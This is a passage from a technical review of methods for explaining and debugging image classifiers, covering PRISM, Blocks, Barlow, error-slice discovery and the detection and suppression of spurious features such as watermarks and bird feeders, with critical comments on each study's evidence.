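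The conclusion is believable but unsurprising. Szandała wrote in 2021 that wolves and coyotes were often confused in his separate research, which was why he chose them for the first PRISM paper. The map is therefore consistent with something he already knew about one pair, which is mildly encouraging for the method but isn't a prediction. The paper gives no error rate for the foxes and no confusion matrix for the five classes, although ImageNet's 50 validation images per class would have been enough to produce one in minutes. Szandała and Maciejewski also do not state how many photographs they clustered or how many tints they used, and both choices could change the map.

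Much simpler methods might have produced the same groups. Coyotes, timber wolves and grey foxes mostly have greyish or brownish coats, Samoyeds are white, and border collies are usually black and white. Averaging the pixels of each animal might separate them without any neural network. If so, we would learn little about VGG-16 from the map. Clustering the original 512 channels would be another useful baseline.

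Backgrounds could also interfere. PRISM colours the scene around an animal if the network responds to it, and the paper describes no step that removes the background before clustering. Szandała wondered whether VGG-16 had recognised a wolf in one of his tests because of the snow rather than the animal. The map may place two species together because they often appear in the same landscape. This would be worth knowing if the network also relies on the landscape to classify them, but otherwise the map would flag a confusion that doesn't occur.

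The map can also reveal confusions only between the classes included in it. For the two unaltered pictures of wolves, VGG-16's leading alternative was "red wolf", which was not among the five. Including all 1,000 ImageNet classes would solve that, but the three components, which can capture differences between canines when the batch contains only five canine classes, would then probably capture much broader contrasts, such as animals against vehicles. Wolves, coyotes and collies might all be nearly the same colour. Splitting the classes into small groups restores the detail, but someone must then decide in advance which classes are worth comparing, which is much of what an automatic detector was supposed to do.

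A detector would also need a rule for flagging ambiguous classes. Five classes make ten pairs, few enough to inspect by eye, but 1,000 classes make 499,500. The rule would have to use distances between the nodes' weights rather than their positions on the grid, because neighbouring nodes can have quite different weights. Its threshold would have to be set using classes whose error rates are known. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, TorchPRISM's code last changed in January 2023. The documentation still presents the same five canines and includes no such rule.

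### The missing steps to outliers and pruning

The clustering could in principle be extended to outliers by inspecting any image that lands among another class or far from every node. Szandała and Maciejewski did not try this in the 2022 paper, which has no mislabelled or out-of-distribution images to find. Landing among another class would also be an ambiguous sign. A coyote that lands among the wolves could be mislabelled, but Szandała and Maciejewski read the map as showing that coyotes and wolves are hard to tell apart anyway. Detection should work better for a mislabelled Samoyed, because the classes are well separated, but a person would also spot that mistake most easily.

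PRISM is less directly useful for pruning. Szandała and Maciejewski write that it focuses on single features, but each of its colours is a mixture of all 512 channels, so removing one filter would not remove a mixture. PRISM computes the weights of each mixture, in the matrix V, but does not show them in the image. One could search V for channels with small weights in the leading components. Those channels contribute little to the colours, but they may still matter to the classification, as any low-variance feature may. Finding out would require removing them and measuring the pruned network's accuracy, which the paper does not do.

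## Blocks and Barlow: finding the classes and conditions where errors concentrate

PRISM's clustering is an attempt to infer from colours which classes a network might confuse. With labelled test images, one can count the confusions directly, and two earlier systems, Blocks and Barlow, start with those counts. Blocks sorts the errors of a 1,000-class network into groups of related classes, while Barlow searches within a single class for the kind of image on which the network fails. Both then use pictures of features to help a person understand the errors already found.

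### Reordering the confusion matrix

A confusion matrix for ImageNet-1k has a million cells, and when the classes are in random order, the errors look like scattered dots. In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) sorted the rows and columns to put similar classes next to each other. If the order is beagle, lorry, collie, van, confusions between the two dogs are interleaved with confusions between the two vehicles. If the order is beagle, collie, lorry, van, the same errors form two square blocks along the diagonal, which is why the system is called Blocks.

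Blocks orders classes using the hierarchy in WordNet, the database of English nouns that supplied ImageNet's classes. In WordNet, birds fall under vertebrates, and vertebrates under organisms. Without such a hierarchy, Blocks can derive an order from the confusions. In the networks that Alsallakh and colleagues examined, more than 98% of the errors fell within two large blocks, natural objects and artefacts. If errors were scattered randomly, two blocks of equal size would contain about half of them. Most of the confusions fell within smaller blocks inside these two.

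The user can then hide every cell with a count below 10. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so the remaining cells are confusions that affect at least a fifth of a class. Those near the diagonal mostly involve very similar classes, while those far from it often come from faults in the dataset:

| Fault | Examples |
|---|---|
| Two classes mean the same thing | missile and projectile; bassinet and cradle |
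| One class is a kind of the other | bolete and mushroom; coffee mug and cup |
| One class is a part of the other | wing and airplane; monitor and desktop computer |
| The meanings overlap | bookstore and library |
| One class is too abstract | groom, which the network confuses with suit |

Alsallakh and colleagues estimated that such faults affect about 5% of the classes. They also found mislabelled images, such as a lion labelled "monkey", by looking at errors where the network was very confident in its own answer and gave the official label a very low probability. They did not report how many of the images found this way were mislabelled.

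All of this came from counts, probabilities and thumbnails of the photographs, without any pictures of features. The confusion matrix is therefore a strong alternative to PRISM. It covers every pair of ImageNet classes at once, whereas the published PRISM map covers only five canines. Fifty images per class are too few to measure rare confusions, although pooling the counts by block helps. The matrix also can't show whether the network or the dataset causes a confusion. Alsallakh and colleagues had to look at the photographs and class names to find out.

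### Matching neurons to groups of classes

Beside the matrix, Blocks can display a response map, which has a row for each class and a column for each neuron of a chosen layer. ("Neuron" here includes a whole convolutional filter with its output.) Each cell gives the neuron's average response to the images of that class. To find the neurons that set a group of classes G apart, Blocks ranks them by

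R(N) = Q₁/₄{f(x) : x in G} / Q₃/₄{f(x) : x not in G}

where f(x) is the total response of neuron N to image x, and Q₁/₄ and Q₃/₄ are the lower and upper quartiles. If three quarters of the vehicle images produce a response of at least 6, and three quarters of all other images produce at most 2, the neuron scores 3 for vehicles. Alsallakh and colleagues call this score relevance, but unlike relevance in CRP, it measures only association.

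In GoogLeNet, a 2014 network, they found no neuron in an early layer that responded specifically to wheeled vehicles, but several in a later one. Some of these neurons also responded strongly to mammals, apparently because they detect a pose that both groups share.

Strawberries are the best example of a feature picture helping to explain errors. For each of the four neurons most relevant to that class, Blocks showed the nine images that activated it most, with saliency maps. One neuron responded to red objects, one to dots, one to bumps and one to roughly triangular shapes. Unripe strawberries and strawberries in greyscale did not activate the red-object neuron, and GoogLeNet often misclassified them.

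Alsallakh and colleagues then converted the whole validation set to greyscale and classified it again. Precision, the share of images assigned to a group that belong there, fell by 60 points for fruit but by only 3 for wheeled vehicles, whose training images vary widely in colour. Among single classes, it fell by 84 points for lifeboats and 58 for tennis balls. This test is stronger evidence than the pictures because it changes one property of the images and measures the effect. The small drop for vehicles also makes it unlikely that greyscale images are hard for the network in general. But anyone could run the test without having seen the pictures or the red detector.

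### Training a network on the hierarchy

The largest measured gain came from retraining. Alsallakh and colleagues noticed that AlexNet, a CNN from 2012, learned to separate natural objects from artefacts in its first pass through the training data, but learned to separate individual classes much later. They trained linear classifiers on each layer's activations to find which groups were already separable at that layer. Then they added temporary branches to AlexNet's convolutional layers. The first branch sorted images into three broad groups, and later branches sorted them into progressively more. They removed the branches after training, so the final network was no larger than the original.

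Its top-1 error fell from 42.6% to 34.33%. Top-5 error, the share of images whose true class is not among the network's five best guesses, fell from 19.6% to 13.02%. Alsallakh and colleagues attribute the whole improvement to the hierarchy. But the extra branches also send error signals directly to the early layers, which they describe as a benefit, and this might reduce error however the classes are grouped. A control with the same branches and randomly chosen groups would have separated the two effects.

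In either case, the design drew on the class hierarchy, the confusion matrices and the linear classifiers, and apparently not on pictures of features. There is also little evidence on how well other people can use Blocks. One outside expert praised it, but Alsallakh and colleagues acknowledge that its usability still needs a study.

### Barlow: searching within a class

The strawberries illustrate a weakness of the confusion matrix. It treats each class as a whole, so if a network is excellent on red strawberries and poor on unripe ones, the matrix shows only the average. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) presented Barlow, a system that automatically looks for conditions, such as unripeness, where errors concentrate.

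Barlow describes images by the features of a robust network, one trained to resist small, deliberately harmful changes to its input. For every training image x with label y, the training procedure looks for the nearby image x′ that causes the greatest loss ℓ, and adjusts the weights θ to reduce that loss:

min over θ of E[ max ℓ(h(x′), y) ], where ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ ρ

Here h is the network, E is the average over the training data, and ρ, which Singla and colleagues set to 3, limits the size of the change. They chose a robust network because its features are easier to recognise in pictures. The analysis then has five steps:

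1. Run all the images through the robust network, and record the values in the layer just before the class scores. For the network they used, a ResNet-50, this gives 2,048 features per image.
2. Collect the images of one class and mark each as a success or a failure of the network under examination. Collecting by true label reveals missed examples of the class. Collecting by predicted label reveals false alarms.
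3. Keep the 20 features that carry the most information about which images failed.
4. Train a decision tree on them. The tree splits the images by rules such as "feature 1081 is below 0.5461", with at most three splits in a row, and each final group is called a leaf.
5. Report the leaves with many errors, and show pictures of the features that define them so that a person can name the condition.

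Barlow can examine a network other than the robust one, and in the main examples it examined an ordinary ResNet-50. When it does, the features describe the photographs, so Barlow finds image properties associated with failure but does not show that the failing network uses those features.

Singla and colleagues define two measures for a group of images C within a larger set S:

error rate: ER(C) = errors in C / images in C

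error coverage: EC(C) = errors in C / errors in S

Barlow ranks leaves by the product ER × EC because a leaf needs both measures to be high. Three images that all fail have an error rate of 100% but account for almost none of the errors. The sum of ER × EC over all leaves is the average leaf error rate, or ALER, which is the expected error rate of the leaf containing a randomly chosen error. The base error rate, or BER, is the error rate of the whole set. The amount by which ALER exceeds BER measures how well the tree has concentrated the errors.

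### How an average hides a failure

Baseballs are the clearest case. The ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified 10.69% of the images labelled "baseball", which would hardly stand out in a list of classes ranked by accuracy. Barlow split them by a feature that Singla and colleagues named "baseball stitch pattern". The published rates fit these counts, for a class of 1,300 images:

| Stitching feature | Images | Errors | Error rate |
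|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 855 | 4 | 0.5% |
| Weak | 445 | 135 | 30.3% |
| All | 1,300 | 139 | 10.7% |

About a third of the images account for 97% of the errors. The average error is low only because most photographs in the dataset show the stitching clearly. If the stitching were weak in 80% of the photographs, as it might be with balls seen from a distance, the same two rates would produce an average error of about 24%.

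Other classes show smaller concentrations:

| Class | Condition | Base error rate | Error rate under the condition | Share of the class's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monastery | little greenery | 38.61% | 63.45% | 35.43% |
| Maillot (a swimsuit) | water | 65.92% | 75.64% | 48.19% |
| Purse | no clear buckle | 30.85% | 41.79% | 64.09% |
| Trench coat | not light-coloured | 13.39% | 31.96% | 82.27% |
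| Tiger cat | no close-up of a face | 49.69% | 87.54% | 44.58% |

The paper's opening illustration gives the first two as "monastery", "greenery", +24.84% and "maillot", "water", +9.72%. These labels are easy to misread because the error for monasteries rises when greenery is absent, while the error for maillots rises when water is present. The increases are also in percentage points. In relative terms, the error rate rises by 64% for monasteries and 15% for maillots.

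Maillot is a poor example of a hidden failure because its 66% error rate already makes the problem obvious. ImageNet has a second class called "maillot, tank suit", so overlapping labels probably cause many of the errors. A confusion matrix would confirm this faster than searching the images for water.

Incorrect labels may also explain the errors on tiger cats. The leaf without close-up faces contains about a quarter of the class, close to Kisel and colleagues' estimate of the share of its images that actually show tigers. If these are largely the same images, the fix is to relabel them. One engineer who tried Barlow on this class, with a different network, instead proposed checking for green backgrounds and adding more varied photographs.

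Singla and colleagues used ImageNet's training images because the validation set has only 50 per class. At an error rate of 10.69%, that would leave about five misclassified baseballs to analyse. But *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) recommends separate validation data because deep networks usually fit their training data almost perfectly. ResNet-50 still makes errors on its training images, but they may be unusual ones. It was trained to predict each image's official label, so the images it still gets wrong are likely to include more bad labels than its errors on new images would. The published error rates were also measured on the same images used to choose the tree's features and thresholds, which tends to exaggerate the differences between them. The gap for baseballs is far too wide to be explained by this, but an increase of 10 points might shrink on new photographs.

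### Naming the feature

Barlow's tree finds the leaves using only numerical feature values, and the images help people interpret the features, for example by recognizing feature 1081 as "stitching". For each feature, Singla and colleagues show the images that activate it most, heatmaps of where it is active, and versions of those images altered by a program to amplify it. In one example, the top images contained sky, water and ground, and the heatmaps highlighted the ground. In another, the heatmaps highlighted a monkey's body, tail and face in different photographs, but the altered images exaggerated the limbs and tail.

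To test these visualisations, Singla and colleagues showed 1,200 of them to 312 crowd workers, nearly always with five workers for each. For more than 800 features, the average ratings for ease of description and for confidence were above 3, the midpoint of the scale. Workers found the heatmaps most useful in 43% of the answers and the altered images most useful in 18%, and they named both in 32%.

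Workers could find a feature easy to describe and still describe it incorrectly. For one feature in images classified as "scuba diver", which the paper lists among the easy examples, the five descriptions were "tube or human", "glowing faces", "black", "monkey-like" and "square face". The paper gives agreement scores for five easy and five difficult examples, based on how similar in meaning the workers' longer descriptions were, and the average is 0.42 for each set. Ten selected examples can't establish whether ease and agreement are related, but they give no sign that workers agreed more about the features they found easy.

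Fourteen machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft then used Barlow for an hour each, on two classes. All could describe the features for at least one class, and ten could do so for both. The first class always came from five that Singla and colleagues had selected because crowd workers found their features easy, so it is less impressive that every participant could describe at least one. Most participants were enthusiastic, and the fix they suggested most often was to collect more data.

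Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, point out that nobody checked whether the practitioners' conclusions were correct. They ran this check on two later algorithms, PlaneSpot and the one from *Domino* (2022). Fifteen computer science students looked at groups of 20 images on which a network often failed to detect an object, and described the kind of image they thought caused the failures. The researchers then collected other images that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if the network's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points lower than on images of the object in general.

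With Domino's groups, 73% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were no more likely to be correct (60%, compared with 61% for the two algorithms overall). For three quarters of the groups, the three people who saw them did not all describe the same condition.

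Johnson and colleagues suspect that the algorithms pick out the failures within a category and leave out its successes. A group full of undetected broccoli on pizza may therefore look convincing even if the network detects most broccoli on pizza. Barlow is less prone to this problem, because a leaf includes every image in the class that satisfies the rule, whether or not the network classifies it correctly. But the rule concerns the value of a feature, and "no buckle" is a person's interpretation of that feature. To check that interpretation, someone would have to sort purses by hand into those with and without buckles and compare the error rates. Showing that the missing buckle causes the errors would take another step, such as painting the buckle out of photographs that the network classifies correctly.

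### What newer methods have changed

Researchers now call such a group of failures an error slice, and most recent methods describe it in words. Domino clusters images using CLIP, a model related to OpenCLIP, and retrieves phrases that fit each cluster. *HiBug2* (2025) instead generates visual attributes for the task first, tags the images with them, and then searches for combinations of tags with many errors. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) also uses written reports and metadata for medical images, which can reveal causes such as the angle of an X-ray.

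Saliency maps have become less popular in this field. *VISLIX* (2025), which presents an interactive tool for object detection, argues that they work for individual images but need expert interpretation, invite confirmation bias and do not scale to large datasets.

Text descriptions share a problem with Barlow, since they come from a separate model and may have nothing to do with why the examined network failed. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named concepts such as "medium size" or "lake" and then derives the class from those predictions. The method selects the concepts that most affect the answers on misclassified images, clusters the images by those concepts, and names each cluster by the concepts that most determine which images belong to it.

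One test of CB-SLICE used Waterbirds, a dataset in which land birds usually appear on land and waterbirds on water. The network classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly, so although errors were expected there, "land birds on water" describes the failure too broadly. CB-SLICE found a narrower group in which the network had also wrongly predicted "medium size". About 94% of the birds with that annotation are waterbirds, so the mistaken size and the water background together led to the wrong answer.

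Konforti and colleagues compared methods on four datasets with known error groups, training the network in two ways on each. They measured what fraction of the ten most typical images in the best-matching slice belonged to the known group. CB-SLICE had the highest average in seven of the eight comparisons. On jointly trained networks for Waterbirds, it scored 0.83, compared with 0.62 for Domino.

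The comparison favours CB-SLICE, however, because its list of concepts already included the attributes that defined most of the known groups. The researchers added background to the bird concepts, and in a test with handwritten digits they coloured some red and added "red" to the list. A condition that nobody had annotated would be much harder to name, and Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that incomplete concepts may weaken the method. Zhang et al. (2025) add in *GH-ESD* that Waterbirds and similar benchmarks mostly contain simplified spurious correlations, so it is unclear how well any of these methods would handle the messier failures of object detection and segmentation.

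## Finding image features that a classifier should not rely on

Methods that start from errors will miss a misleading feature that helps a network answer correctly, like the watermark on ImageNet's photographs of safes. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives the medical example of a network that seemed to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on markers that differed between hospitals. Researchers call such a model a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer. To rule out such reliance, researchers have to find the suspicious feature, show that it changes the network's predictions, and show that no other such features remain. They have made good progress on the first two tasks and very little on the third.

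### The tag in the horse photographs

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on Pascal VOC 2007, an earlier edition of the dataset that Bakken and colleagues used. One was a CNN, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that summarises small patches of the image statistically. On "horse", the CNN had an average precision of 81.6% and the Fisher vector classifier 80.5%, so their scores did not show that they worked differently.

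Lapuschkin and colleagues computed heatmaps for the CNN and the Fisher vector classifier with layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that CRP extends. The CNN's heatmap marked the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's often marked a lower corner of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a small copyright tag there, from an online collection of horse pictures. The tag also appeared in the test images, so relying on it improved the classifier's score.

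Finding such a tag by eye means looking through a lot of heatmaps. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) groups them automatically. The program shrinks each heatmap of a class to a 20 × 20 grid and links it to the heatmaps most similar to it. A matrix W has a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 for every other pair, and a diagonal matrix D holds the number of links of each heatmap. The program then computes the eigenvalues of

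L = D − W

The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of completely separate groups. Suppose six heatmaps form two groups of three, with links between all members of a group and none between the groups. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. Adding one link between the groups changes them to 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Only one is now zero, but the wide gap after the second still indicates two groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of L so that they could compare classes of different sizes.

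For the Fisher vector classifier, SpRAy sorted the horse heatmaps into four groups: horses with riders, hurdles and other show-jumping scenery, tags in portrait photographs, and tags in landscape photographs. Clustering the CNN's heatmaps did not separate out the tags, and neither did clustering the photographs. Clustering the photographs is a useful baseline of a kind the PRISM experiment lacks, because it shows that the heatmaps contributed something the images alone did not.

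When Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, its prediction changed from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag made almost no difference to the CNN. They edited only a few pictures, but across the whole test set, the Fisher vector classifier also detected a considerably larger share of the horses in photographs with the tag than in those without it, while the CNN was largely unaffected.

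SpRAy rediscovered the tag, which the researchers already knew about from inspecting heatmaps by hand. It also revealed that the CNN had learned to use padding as evidence for "aeroplane". The researchers had made the photographs square by repeating the pixels at the border, which usually added strips of plain blue to photographs of aeroplanes. A manual inspection of heatmaps for all 20 classes had not revealed the CNN's reliance on these strips. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

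Both artefacts have a fairly fixed position, which suits SpRAy because the method compares where the relevance lies, not which feature is there. This is probably why it split the same tag into two groups, one for each orientation of the photograph. A bird feeder would be harder to find this way because it can hang anywhere in a picture. The heatmap also can't separate the feeder from the bird if it highlights both together.

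### Weighting the components by the class score

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin et al., 2022) searches all 1,000 ImageNet classes for spurious features, using principal components instead of heatmaps. The method multiplies each activation by its weight in the class score before computing the components, whereas PFV and PRISM choose the directions in which activations vary most, whether or not any class score depends on them.

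Let φ(x) be the list of activations for image x in the layer just before the class scores, and wₖ the list of weights that the final layer uses for class k. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry gives

ψₖ(x) = wₖ ∘ φ(x)

The entries of ψₖ(x) and a constant bₖ add up to the class score, so each entry is an amount of score. The method takes the training images of class k, subtracts their mean ψ̄ₖ, and computes principal components v₁, v₂ and so on. Component l then contributes

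αₗ(x) = ⟨1, vₗ⟩ · ⟨ψₖ(x) − ψ̄ₖ, vₗ⟩

The second factor measures how far the image lies along the component. The first is the sum of the entries of vₗ, which converts that distance into score. Because the components are perpendicular and together cover the whole space, their contributions add up exactly to the class score:

fₖ(x) = Σₗ αₗ(x) + ⟨1, ψ̄ₖ⟩ + bₖ

The last two terms are the same for every image.

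The earlier made-up example for PFV had three channels, A, B and C, with weights of 0.1, 0 and 50. C decided the class score, but A and B accounted for 99.9% of the variance. The same numbers can represent four images of one class instead of four positions. After weighting, A varies between 0 and 0.4, B is always 0, and C varies between 0 and 10. C now accounts for 99.8% of the variance and becomes the first component, with a contribution of +5 in the two high-scoring images and −5 in the other two.

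This largely answers the objection that high variance is not the same as importance, but gaps remain. If two weighted channels always move by equal amounts in opposite directions, their component can have a large variance, but its entries add up to zero, so it contributes nothing to the score. The formula for α shows this, while a ranking by variance hides it. The weighting is also done for one class at a time, so a feature that raises the scores for "timber wolf" and "coyote" equally would look important for both, although it does not help the network choose between them.

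### From components to 322 suspicious features

The search used a robust ResNet-50, as Barlow does. For each class, the program took the 128 components with the most variance and generated a picture for each, starting from plain grey and changing the pixels within a fixed limit to increase α. It then kept the ten components whose pictures the network assigned to the class with the highest confidence. If a picture shows a feeder but no bird and the network still classifies it as a hummingbird with high confidence, the feeder alone may be enough for that classification. An ordinary network would have produced meaningless noise instead of recognizable pictures.

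A machine-learning researcher inspected the ten components for each class. For each component, the researcher saw the generated picture, the five training images with the highest α, and Grad-CAM heatmaps computed for α instead of the class score. A component counted as spurious if the picture mainly showed something other than the object, the five training images consistently contained that thing, and the heatmaps lay mostly off the object. Inspecting one class took about 45 seconds, and all 1,000 took about 13 hours.

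The researcher marked 337 components as spurious. A second person removed those they disagreed with, which left 322 components in 233 classes. The spurious features included bird feeders for "hummingbird", graffiti for "freight car", eucalyptus leaves for "koala" and water jets for "fireboat". A feature can cause problems without being common. The feeder was visible in 15% of the hummingbird training images, and part of it in another 15%. The second check could remove false alarms but not recover features that the first person had overlooked.

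### Photographs of a feeder without a hummingbird

Neuhaus and colleagues call a spurious feature harmful if it can trigger a class without the object being there. They tested this on real photographs from OpenImages, which has about 9 million. For each of 100 features, they sorted the photographs by α and kept those that at least two of four classifiers assigned to the feature's class. Two people then picked 75 that contained the feature but not the object. The resulting test set, Spurious ImageNet, has 7,500 photographs.

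To score a network on, say, "hummingbird", they compared these 75 photographs with ImageNet's validation images of hummingbirds. The AUC is the probability that the network considers "hummingbird" more likely for a randomly chosen photograph of the bird than for one with only the spurious feature. A perfect network would score 1, and guessing would give 0.5. The table shows the averages over all 100 classes, before and after a repair called SpuFix:

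| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC | Mean AUC with SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.4% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 81.2% | 0.851 | 0.860 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ConvNeXt-L, first trained on the larger ImageNet-21k | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |

The robust network used to find the features depended on them much more than the other networks did. But the ordinary networks were affected too, which suggests that the problem comes largely from the training images. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k probably helps because some of the features, such as flags and bird feeders, are separate classes in that dataset.

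This is much better evidence than a suspicious picture, because the photographs are real and unedited. But it does not show how often a network will mistake an ordinary photograph of a feeder for a hummingbird, since the researchers chose the photographs partly because classifiers got them wrong. The component also covers more than its name suggests. Many of the photographs it retrieved for "hummingbird" showed red flowers, and the researchers had to search Flickr for more photographs of feeders to use as illustrations.

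A high AUC can hide a serious problem, because AUC depends only on how the probabilities are ranked. The spurious feature for "quill" is handwriting. The ConvNeXt-L first trained on ImageNet-21k had an AUC of 0.93 for this class, but it still classified over 70% of the photographs of handwriting as "quill". It usually gave only a slightly higher probability when there was a quill. For "puck", Neuhaus and colleagues report that all the photographs without a puck were classified as "puck". They conclude that the network never learned the object, which is tiny or invisible in many training images, and recognises ice hockey instead.

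### Suppressing the features

SpuFix removes the positive contribution of every component that people marked as spurious:

new score = fₖ(x) − Σₗ max(αₗ(x), 0), for l in the spurious components of class k

This requires no retraining. On the robust ResNet-50, the AUC rose for 95 of the 100 classes, and for "bookshop" it rose from 0.332 to 0.932. Overall accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points. Neuhaus and colleagues consider this partly an improvement, because some of the correct answers that were lost had been right for the wrong reason. For example, the beam is often not visible in the cropped test images for "balance beam".

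The main test is somewhat circular, since the researchers used α to find the photographs and SpuFix then subtracts α. They therefore collected ten more photographs for each of three classes without using any network to select them:

| Class | Spurious feature | Wrongly assigned to the class, before → after | Mean probability of the class, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird | bird feeder | 6 → 3 | 0.57 → 0.13 |
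| Gondola | buildings and canal | 8 → 4 | 0.61 → 0.13 |
| Flagpole | US flag | 7 → 0 | 0.70 → 0.05 |

Of the 30 photographs, 21 triggered the wrong class before the repair and 7 did afterwards. The sample is small, but the effect is large and doesn't depend on how the main test set was built. The seven remaining errors suggest that the network can also use these features, or others in the same photographs, through components that nobody marked.

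To apply SpuFix to another network, the program finds the direction in that network's weighted activations that varies most closely with α over the training images of the class. The gains there are much smaller, as the table of AUCs shows. The other networks had less room to improve, and the matching is only approximate.

### Searching the neurons with words

Neuhaus and colleagues needed a person to look at thousands of components. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) replaced much of this work with a text search. For each neuron, SemanticLens collects the images that activate it most and uses CRP to crop them to the relevant part. A CLIP model then converts the crops into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for images and the texts that describe them. The average of these embeddings, ϑ, represents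 the neuron.

The user writes one list of valid features for a class and another of spurious ones. The program scores the neuron against each list:

a = max over t in the list of [cos(t, ϑ) − cos(t₀, ϑ)]

Here t is the embedding of a description, t₀ is the embedding of an empty text, and cos measures similarity. A neuron with a positive score on the spurious list is suspicious. If neither score is positive, the neuron is "unexpected", and someone should inspect it. CRP also measures how relevant each neuron was to the class.

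Dreyer and colleagues tried this on the class "ox" with a ResNet-50. Some of the relevant neurons responded to curved horns or short, rough fur, but others responded to palm trees, carts and Indian people. The researchers identified the palm trees and the people by inspecting neurons that matched none of their descriptions. The example therefore needed human intervention, although Fraunhofer HHI (2025), the institute that developed SemanticLens, described it as working without any when announcing its publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. A text search is quick when the user already suspects a particular feature, such as watermarks, but it can't tell the user which features to search for.

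They then generated images with these cues but no ox. With a single cue, the network's score for "ox" was nearly always lower than for real photographs of oxen (AUC above 0.98). With all three cues together, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five predictions for over half of the images. A neuron can therefore be highly relevant to a class even though its cue has little effect alone, and testing the cues one at a time would have made them seem nearly harmless.

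Dreyer and colleagues examined 26 other classes and found that all of them relied partly on spurious or background features, such as snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver". These are grounds for suspicion, and each would need its own test on images. The count also depends on the user's lists, since a legitimate feature missing from them will not count as valid. VGG-16 was harder to audit because several of its neurons respond to more than one kind of thing and so match no single description well.

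Finding the neurons responsible for an unwanted feature may not be enough to fix a network. Dreyer and colleagues examined a VGG-16 that distinguishes melanoma from other skin conditions, and found neurons that respond to rulers, blue plasters and red skin. They removed 40 of the 512 neurons in the layer before the class scores. Accuracy on clean images improved slightly, but the network remained highly sensitive to the artefacts. Adding a red tint still reduced accuracy on the non-melanoma images by over 20%.

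This fall is odd because the red-skin neurons had counted in favour of "other", the non-melanoma class, so more red should have made that answer more likely. Perhaps a tint over the whole image affects the network differently from naturally red skin, or the label "red skin" doesn't quite describe what the neurons detect.

Retraining worked much better. The researchers removed training images with artefacts and pasted artificial artefacts at random onto the rest, which made the network much less sensitive to them. However, the test also used pasted artefacts, so the retrained network had been trained on similar images. *Corner Cases* (2025) cautions more generally that we know less about how well such repairs work when the size and position of the object change.

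*Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) tests a different repair, which removes a watermark from the training images before retraining. The experiment imitates a human overseer with a mask that marks exactly where the watermark is. This makes it easier to compare explanation methods fairly, but assumes that someone has already noticed the watermark.

### How many features a search misses

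Spurious ImageNet shows roughly how incomplete these searches are. Singla and Feizi's earlier project, Salient ImageNet, looked for spurious features by inspecting the five most important neurons for each class. It reported none for 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet, so it found at most 54 of 100 features that are known to trigger the wrong class. The 46 classes include "hummingbird", "koala" and "freight car". Salient ImageNet used a different robust network, which may have relied less on some of the features, but Neuhaus and colleagues confirmed that the ones they had found for these three classes also misled that network.

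One reason for the gap is that the top neurons often respond to the same thing. For "badger", three of the five top neurons had the same five top images. For "groom", four neurons looked nearly identical, yet people labelled three of them spurious and one a genuine feature of the class. Principal components overlap less because they must be perpendicular.

But Neuhaus and colleagues must have missed some spurious features too. Salient ImageNet lists 630 in 357 classes, compared with their 322 in 233, so at least 124 classes appear only on the earlier list. Some of the difference comes from Salient ImageNet's looser criteria, which did not require a feature to be harmful. But Neuhaus and colleagues also inspected only ten components per class, and their method misses cues that are equally strong in every training image of a class, because a cue with no variance becomes part of the constant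 term in the score.

Other faults may not show up as a region or an object. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) notes that heatmaps and similar methods can miss a network's sensitivity to scale, position or colour profile, and cannot highlight the absence of a feature. If a network answers "other" because an image has no ruler in it, a heatmap has no ruler to highlight.

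Researchers can also search for such features without looking inside the network. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-4 to list objects that often appear alongside a target, used an object detector to find photographs with and without them, and compared how often models that process both images and text recognised the target. Llama-3.2 recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes but only 83% in unusual settings such as a warehouse. This method is a strong baseline to compare visual explanations against, because it measures the effect on predictions directly and names each cue. However, the photographs may differ in other ways, and GPT-4 can only suggest cues that someone might expect. The researchers also filtered out cues that the detector would struggle with, such as sunlight, and say they aimed for precision rather than completeness.

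Combining several of these searches would catch more unwanted features, but it could not prove that none were missed. Researchers can measure the share a method misses only when they know all the unwanted features in advance, as in experiments with planted cues.

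## Tests with planted faults: do explanations help people find them?

In two studies with planted faults, Adebayo and colleagues found that heatmaps can help confirm a fault that someone already suspects but seldom lead people to one that nobody has mentioned. Both studies mainly tested saliency maps, and there is still little evidence on whether feature-level explanations do better.

### Four faults and a sales decision

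Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted four kinds of fault:

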